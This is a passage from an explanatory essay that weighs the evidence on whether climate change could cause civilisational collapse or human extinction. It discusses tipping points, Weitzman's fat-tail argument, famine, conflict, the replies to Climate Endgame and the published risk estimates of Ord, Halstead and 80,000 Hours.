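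The economist Steve Keen, the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and others replied in 2022 that a figure of 1.4% at 6°C can't be reconciled with the scientific literature. For example, in Dietz's model, a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation slightly reduces total damage because it cools countries that are otherwise warming, but the model leaves out the effects on rainfall, storms and fisheries. Dietz and colleagues answered that their estimates are informative but probably too low, as they had said in the original paper.

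Some of their estimates may also be too high. The largest effect in their model comes from methane frozen under the seabed, which Armstrong McKay and co-authors do not count as a tipping point because it would escape gradually. Still, the 1.4% is better read as the cost of the effects economists have managed to model than as the cost of passing eight tipping points in a world 6°C warmer.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

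Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the worst cases could matter more than everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He reasoned that without data from a much hotter world, researchers can't tell how widely the possible outcomes spread around the average. They therefore have to allow for a very wide spread, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than under a bell curve of known width. Statisticians call the resulting distribution fat-tailed.

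Weitzman then assumed, as economists usually do, that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. In a common version of this assumption, people with a tenth of today's consumption value it 100 times as much, and people with a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much. The table multiplies these values by the chance of each outcome, using invented probabilities:

| Loss of consumption | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Chance with a fat tail | Value × chance | Chance with a thin tail | Value × chance |
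|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 |

With the thin tail, the worst outcomes soon add almost nothing to the total, but with the fat tail each one adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer.

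He did not take it literally, and accepted that there must be some limit to what people would pay to prevent extinction. But he pointed out that the answer then depends on where an economist sets that limit and on probabilities that nobody can measure. If he is right, a calculation like Lomborg's can look precise only because it leaves out the worst outcomes, which matter most.

### Nordhaus's reply

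Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The chance of disaster has to fall more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, and in many fat-tailed distributions it falls too fast. If the chance in the table fell a thousandfold at each step instead of tenfold, the products would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would be finite.

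He also objected to the assumption that a dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. That assumption implies that people should pay almost any price to avoid even the tiniest chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid, and people don't behave that way. If the value has an upper limit, the result is no longer infinite.

Nordhaus argued that people would learn and change course. When he tested extreme inputs in his DICE model, it produced an economic catastrophe only if he combined a very sensitive climate, steeply rising damage and a failure to cut emissions.

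Nordhaus is right that the theorem doesn't prove that climate policy is worth any price. In his example, Weitzman gave a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, once slow feedbacks are included, which newer evidence on climate sensitivity makes hard to believe. But the argument about learning is weaker for tipping points. An ice sheet can pass its threshold decades before anyone is sure it has, and by then cutting emissions may only slow its collapse. Weitzman's more modest point, that an average without the worst cases is a poor guide to how much insurance to buy, still holds.

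### Shellenberger's comparison with asteroids

Shellenberger argues in *Apocalypse Never* that tipping points are so uncertain and complex that many tipping-point scenarios are unscientific. He accepts that a catastrophic tipping point is possible, but says there is no evidence that it would be more likely or worse than an asteroid impact, a supervolcano or an unusually deadly influenza.

The comparison is reasonable for severity but not for probability. An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in half a million years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. In a quarter of climate models, the Atlantic circulation appears to be heading for a shutdown even with low emissions. Those models could be badly wrong and the risk would still be far above 1 in 5,000. People can also reduce this risk by emitting less, but they can't reduce the risk of a supervolcano eruption.

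### Whether a tipping point could cause extinction

None of the tipping points in the table could plausibly kill everyone by itself. The ice sheets would melt too slowly, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would leave much of the world habitable, and Amazon dieback and permafrost thaw would add too little warming.

Tipping points might be more dangerous together. Global Tipping Points reports that most of the 20 interactions its researchers examined make other tipping points more likely, and that 45% of them involve the Atlantic circulation. For example, meltwater from Greenland weakens the circulation, which could dry out parts of the Amazon. But such a chain need not produce unlimited warming. If both ice sheets, the Amazon and the permafrost all tipped, the largest estimates in the table would add up to about 0.8°C of extra warming. Sudden thawing of smaller patches of permafrost could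 add about another 0.3°C by 2300. Together, these would turn 2.9°C of warming into about 4°C, far below the 7°C at which some regions would start to become too hot to survive in.

Global Tipping Points also warns that "mass mortality" becomes likely if climate change goes unchecked. Its researchers acknowledge that they inferred much of this from general studies of climate damage, because few people have studied what tipping points would do to societies. Mass mortality would also fall far short of extinction, though it could still be a global catastrophe.

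A planet normally sheds more heat as it warms, which is why warming stops. In a true runaway, this no longer happens. Scientists think Venus went through one when its air filled with so much water vapour that a hotter surface could no longer send more heat to space, and the oceans boiled away. A steamy atmosphere on Earth could shed about 280 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 240 the planet absorbs from the Sun. Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson concluded in a 2012 review that adding carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause a full runaway even in principle. They could not completely rule out a jump to a much hotter climate, because the physics of hot, steamy air is poorly understood. It is somewhat reassuring that the Earth was more than 10°C warmer about 50 million years ago than before industrialisation, and no runaway followed.

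The most worrying candidate for such a jump is the loss of low clouds over the subtropical oceans, which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2019 Tapio Schneider and colleagues simulated a small patch of these clouds and found that they broke up when carbon dioxide rose above about 1,200 parts per million, and that losing them added roughly 8°C of warming. Together with the warming from the carbon dioxide itself, that could make most places where people now live too hot to survive in without artificial cooling. Armstrong McKay and co-authors leave these clouds out of their main list of tipping points because they consider the evidence too limited.

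Carbon dioxide is also far below 1,200 parts per million. If half of the emissions in the High scenario stayed in the air, the concentration would be about 670 parts per million in 2100. Reaching 1,200 would take around 12,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 300 years of emissions at today's rate. It would take less if oceans and forests absorbed a smaller share.

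## Famine, war and the collapse of civilisation

Heat, floods and tipping points are very unlikely to kill everyone directly. The more serious argument for existential risk is that they could set off famines and wars. Researchers know much less about these indirect effects than about the climate, because they depend on how people react. For example, if a drought ruins a harvest and the government bans food exports, the ban can do more damage than the drought.

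### The case in *Climate Endgame*

Worldwide collapse and human extinction are "dangerously underexplored" as possible results of warming, according to Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*. They don't estimate how likely either is, but they give four reasons for concern:

- Changes in climate played a part in the fall of several past societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions.
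- Warming could trigger other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Food shortages, lost land and economic damage could add up until several systems fail together, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.
- A hotter climate could make it harder to recover from some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

Shocks can also make each other worse. For example, if a cyclone knocks out a region's electricity, a heatwave can then kill people who can't run fans or air conditioning.

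*Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022) defines collapse as a society's loss of the ability to keep order and provide basics such as food and water, and describes three degrees of it. In a local collapse, some vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world adapts. In a "broken world", many cities and states have failed and those that remain are short of food and water. In a global collapse, people have abandoned nearly all large cities, no working states remain and the population has fallen sharply. A global collapse might take a century or more, as each failure weakened the remaining states, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if nobody ever rebuilt.

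A year later, in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023), the same three philosophers called global collapse this century a "non-negligible risk", arguing that many experts see 4°C of warming as the danger point and that 4°C is within the projected range for high emissions. It is still within that range now that the highest scenario has been retired, since the new High scenario extends to 4.4°C. But if policies stay as they were in 2025, the chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 is only about 3%. The danger point also rests largely on experts' warnings, and there is little research on how a modern state would fail at that temperature.

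### Several harvests failing at once

A worldwide food crisis could begin with heat or drought in several exporting countries in the same year. Prices would jump, and governments would ban exports to protect their own people. Countries that depend on imports could then run short even if they could pay, and hunger could cause riots and bring down governments.

Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize regions. It puts the yearly chance of production losses above 10% at 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. At 7% a year, such a loss would have about an even chance of happening at least once in a decade:

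1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%

They say these regions grow 87% of the world's maize, but that is their share of exports. China alone grows about a fifth of the world's maize and exports very little. The loss would also be smaller than it sounds, because people feed most maize to animals or turn it into fuel. People could eat that maize instead, though rich buyers might outbid the hungry.

The food price crisis of 2007–2008 shows how much prices depend on governments. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports, importers rushed to buy, and the world price of rice roughly tripled within months, even though the harvest was a record. Riots broke out in dozens of countries and Haiti's prime minister lost his job, but prices then fell and no state collapsed.

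A much worse precedent is the famine of 1876–78, when drought struck India, China, Brazil and parts of Africa at about the same time. The famine may have killed 50 million people, about 3.5% of the world's population. British officials let India keep exporting grain while people starved. Natural swings in the climate can therefore ruin harvests on several continents at once, but bad government was a major reason so many people died.

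Lomborg responds that richer societies no longer starve in droughts, because they can store food and buy it from elsewhere. The steep fall in famine deaths since the 1920s supports him. His argument is weaker when their usual suppliers have bad harvests too. Kemp and colleagues accept that trade protects people from local failures, but warn that a network with a few dominant suppliers is fragile.

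The most extreme predictions have little research behind them. Johan Rockström, an agronomist and one of Kemp's co-authors, told Shellenberger that he doubted whether a world 4°C warmer could support eight billion people, or even half that number. When Shellenberger asked whether anyone had studied food production at 4°C, Rockström said he had not seen such a study. Shellenberger then pointed to one by Rockström's colleagues in Potsdam, which found that production could increase even at 4–5°C. That finding concerns long-run output, so it doesn't rule out a few disastrous years, but it is good evidence against four billion deaths from a permanent food shortage.

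### Heat and migration

About 30 million people live in places where the yearly average temperature is above 29°C. By comparing maps of future temperature and population, Kemp and colleagues project that about 2 billion will by around 2070 if emissions are high and the population grows rapidly. Many of the places that would be this hot are in states that are already unstable.

The scenario behind the map reaches 2.8°C of warming by about 2070. The newer Medium scenario reaches 2.9°C in 2100, so similar heat would arrive about thirty years later. The map does not show how many people would leave. Khartoum already averages about 30°C, and millions of people have lived there. Air conditioning can make such heat bearable for those who can afford it, and the poorest often can't afford to move. Shellenberger quotes the IPCC's finding that disasters clearly displace people but there is only "limited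 evidence" that climate change is the direct cause.

Even modest migration can have large political effects. Around 1.3 million people, many of them Syrians, applied for asylum in Europe in 2015, or about one for every 400 residents. Even so, Steel and colleagues link their arrival to the rise of right-wing populism. A much larger movement could bring harsh governments to power or cause border conflicts. But Europe's institutions survived the arrivals of 2015, so they are weak evidence that migration could bring down a rich state.

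### Climate and civil war

Drought can contribute to civil war by ruining farmers, some of whom move to crowded cities or join armed groups. Steel and colleagues give Syria as a possible example, where a severe drought preceded the war that began in 2011. Model simulations suggest that human influence had made such a drought more than twice as likely. Steel and colleagues add that existing political conflict and an incompetent government may have been crucial. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of the health literature, likewise argues that a heatwave could not end civilisation without "social co-factors".

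Researchers disagree about how strong the link between climate and conflict is in general. In 2013 Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies and found that conflict between groups rises by about 14% for each standard deviation of warming or extreme rainfall. They expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050, which would imply 28–56% more conflict. A group led by Halvard Buhaug of the Peace Research Institute Oslo replied that Hsiang's team had chosen and combined the studies badly, and that the evidence was mixed and inconclusive.

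The best attempt to settle the dispute is a 2019 assessment in *Nature*, for which Katharine Mach's team questioned 11 experts who had often disagreed. Their best estimates were that climate had influenced 3–20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. On average, they put the chance that warming would substantially increase that risk at 13% for 2°C and 26% for 4°C, though these are judgements about conditions nobody has observed.

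Shellenberger quotes the same assessment, which found poverty and weak states "substantially more influential" than climate so far. His main example is the Congo, whose wars in the 1990s and 2000s involved nine African countries and killed three to five million people, mostly through disease and starvation. He blames Belgian colonial rule, corrupt presidents and Rwanda's support for armed groups. He concludes that natural resources don't determine whether a country is prosperous and peaceful, since the Congo has plenty of land, forests and minerals, while Japan has few natural resources and is both.

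Shellenberger is right about the main causes of conflict so far, but poverty and climate are not fully separate causes. He cites the Oslo institute's finding that low income is the best predictor of armed conflict. Warming is expected to reduce incomes most in hot, poor countries, so it would worsen the condition he considers decisive. His example is more persuasive on whether civilisation would survive. The wars killed millions and left much of the country without a working government, but they never endangered civilisation elsewhere.

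Shellenberger also argues that no IPCC report contains an apocalyptic scenario, and that rich countries' roads, power supplies and flood defences will keep working at any plausible level of warming. The lack of such a scenario is weak evidence, because none of the IPCC's 14 special reports has covered catastrophic climate change. Koonin relies mainly on forecasts of small economic losses. If those forecasts are right, there would be little to trigger these chains of events.

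### War between nuclear powers

A nuclear war could kill far more people than any civil war. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead (2023) writes that warming would most plausibly lead to one if failed harvests caused a civil war that then drew in other countries. Some evidence suggests that countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes with others. But few researchers have studied how warming affects wars between states, partly because such wars have become rare since 1945.

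Halstead finds it hard to see how warming could be an important cause of war between the United States and Russia or China. A war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, is more plausible, though other causes still seem much more important. India and Pakistan both depend on the rivers of the Indus basin. Their 1960 treaty on sharing the water survived several wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after a terrorist attack in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days in May. India used water to put pressure on Pakistan during that crisis, though water did not cause it. A severe shortage could make the next crisis more dangerous.

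A 2022 modelling study estimated that smoke from an India–Pakistan nuclear war could block enough sunlight to starve more than two billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion. But Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he warns that the arsenals will probably grow. Nuclear war could be the worst catastrophe discussed here, but climate change would probably be only a small part of the cause.

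### Past collapses and recovery

Climate contributed to some historical collapses. Angkor, the capital of the Khmer Empire, suffered decades of drought in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, interrupted by violent monsoons that damaged its canals. But the Khmer were also fighting their neighbours, and trade was moving towards the coast. The court moved south and a smaller Khmer kingdom survived. Droughts also struck the Maya as they abandoned their southern cities from about 800, but Chichén Itzá flourished for a time in the drier north, and millions of Maya live in the region today.

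Steel and colleagues accept that climate alone has rarely destroyed a society and that a combination of stresses is a more common cause. They don't find this reassuring, because modern societies could also fail to cope with changes they had the means to survive. They add that the past may be a poor guide to temperatures outside the range in which civilisation developed. Kemp and colleagues are also cautious about historical comparisons, because modern trade and transport make today's world very different. All the known cases were also local, so history provides no example of the global collapse they fear.

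The mass extinctions are an even weaker guide. Halstead notes that several warm periods in the past 145 million years did not bring ecological disaster. Kemp and colleagues reply that carbon dioxide is now rising at a speed without geological precedent. That is a good reason to worry about other species, but it shows little about humans, who can build houses and grow crops.

Halstead agrees with Kemp and colleagues that survivors of a pandemic or nuclear war would find it harder to rebuild in a hotter world. But if 90% of humanity died, the remaining 800 million would need only about a tenth of today's harvest, so they could manage even if warming had halved yields. They would also have far more choice about where to live. The loss of machinery, knowledge and peace would probably hold them back more than the hotter climate would.

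### The replies to *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame* drew several published replies, but none of the critics argued against studying the worst cases. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) disagreed most sharply, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They objected that scientists already pay too much attention to implausible futures, since the two versions of the highest emissions scenario account for about half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. They also pointed out that even in a pessimistic storyline, income per person more than doubles by 2100 in most countries.

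Burgess and colleagues added that fear of catastrophe can do harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s encouraged forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy, which led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. In an international survey of young people, 45% said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. These harms are good reasons to avoid exaggeration, but they don't show that the risk is small.

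In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues rightly answered that a study can use a high emissions scenario without considering famine, war or collapse. They cite a review of 2,143 health research papers, only 9% of which discussed the more extreme effects, such as famine or conflict. Burgess and colleagues are right that researchers overused one scenario, but that overuse did not produce much research on how societies might fail.

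Kemp and colleagues then argued that disaster can begin at any of five stages: emissions, the climate's response, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each stage has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is invented, and a failure at one stage would not by itself cause catastrophe. High emissions hurt people only if warming follows and societies fail to cope with it. If all five stages had to go wrong independently, the same figures would give 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The true probability must be between that and 5%, because some stages can make up for others and a failure at one makes failure at the next more likely. The 5% figure is therefore only an illustration, and it refers to catastrophe, not extinction.

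The other replies were mostly about how to study and govern these risks. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga feared in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game* (2022) that the research could make people feel hopeless, and wanted communities to help design solutions. Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022) that research on extremes does not conflict with democratic action. The disaster researcher Ilan Kelman criticised them for overlooking decades of earlier work and using ideas such as tipping points uncritically. They welcomed the older research in *Reply to Kelman* (2022) but defended the idea of tipping points.

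The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig proposed an independent government body to assess extreme risks, and wanted it to consider even policies the public would hate, such as forced relocation. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp and colleagues rejected undemocratic planning, arguing that large expert-run schemes have often backfired.

### The published odds

A few writers have tried to quantify the existential risk from climate change. Ord gives an estimate in *The Precipice*, Halstead wrote a book-length report on the subject for research on the long-term future, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives its view in *Climate change*.

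| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change in the next century | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe from indirect effects, mainly war | About 1 in 100,000, and hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Contribution to other existential risks | Something like 1 in 1,000 at most |

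Ord's figure is a personal judgement. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that such numbers are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude". Much of the risk he saw came from the possibility that the climate is far more sensitive than expected. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC's range left about a 1 in 6 chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C. The IPCC now considers it 95% likely that sensitivity is below 5°C, and emissions are on a lower path, so Ord says the existential risk has fallen, though he gives no new figure. A commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* objects that the IPCC now expects severe effects at lower temperatures, which could cancel some of the improvement.

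Halstead built several models of direct extinction and one of war between great powers. The war model assigns a number to each part of the problem, so critics can see where they disagree. But Halstead admits that there is "essentially no literature" on many of those parts and that the result can look more precise than it is. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* reports that 19 experts checked the work, but a commenter on the summary doubted that this kind of reasoning could justify more than 99.9% confidence.

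The commenter has a point. If there is a 1% chance that Halstead's reasoning is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 100, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is ten times Halstead's best guess. So a very low estimate depends more on how much we trust the model than on the model's result.

The 80,000 Hours figure is a guess that the indirect risk is at most ten times the direct one, as quoted in a comment on *Climate change problem profile*. The charity also thinks nuclear war is more than ten times as likely as climate change to cause extinction. Together, these figures would put the risk from nuclear war at around 1 in 100. Ord puts it at about 1 in 1,000, the same as his estimate for climate change. The two estimates for nuclear war differ tenfold, even though they come from careful people who know each other's work and researchers have studied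 the risk since the 1950s.

Forecasting tournaments don't settle the matter. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The main questions on catastrophe concerned nuclear weapons, biological risks and artificial intelligence, so these totals can't be read as estimates for climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate, which gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

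*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, agrees with Ord that the narrower range for climate sensitivity makes the worst outcomes less likely. It adds that much uncertainty remains about feedbacks and tipping points. The best-known numerical estimates are still the older ones, and they support "probably well below 1%" much better than they support any exact figure.

### Small chances and large spending

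Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours are much closer to Lomborg, Koonin and Shellenberger on the chance of extinction than to campaigners who predict the end of humanity. Halstead also agrees with Lomborg that average living standards will probably keep rising. But he warns that a significant share of low- and middle-income countries could end up poorer than they are today. He thinks there is a clear moral duty to cut emissions, wants governments to spend more on climate change, and rejects discounting people's welfare merely because they will live later.

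The difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 matters a great deal for spending. Barrage and Nordhaus estimated that a 2°C limit would leave the world about $12 trillion worse off than their cheapest path. Suppose that stricter limit halved the existential risk. The table counts only the eight billion people alive today and does not discount their lives:

| Existential risk without the stricter limit | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
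|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | $300 million |

American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million to prevent one death. By that standard, the 2°C limit would be worth its cost at Ord's original figure but not at Halstead's. Counting future generations, or disasters that kill hundreds of millions without ending civilisation, would make the limit look far better at either figure. Kemp and colleagues therefore describe climate policy as insurance, which people buy even when they don't expect a disaster.

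Halstead and 80,000 Hours nevertheless advise most people who want to reduce existential risk to work on something else. The world already spends more than $640 billion a year on climate change, 80,000 Hours estimates, and far less on preventing engineered pandemics or nuclear war, so an extra dollar or researcher should achieve more in those fields. Lomborg also ranks causes by what an extra dollar can do, but he uses the method to argue against deep cuts in emissions. Halstead's advice is about where to put additional money and effort, and does not imply that governments should spend less on climate change.
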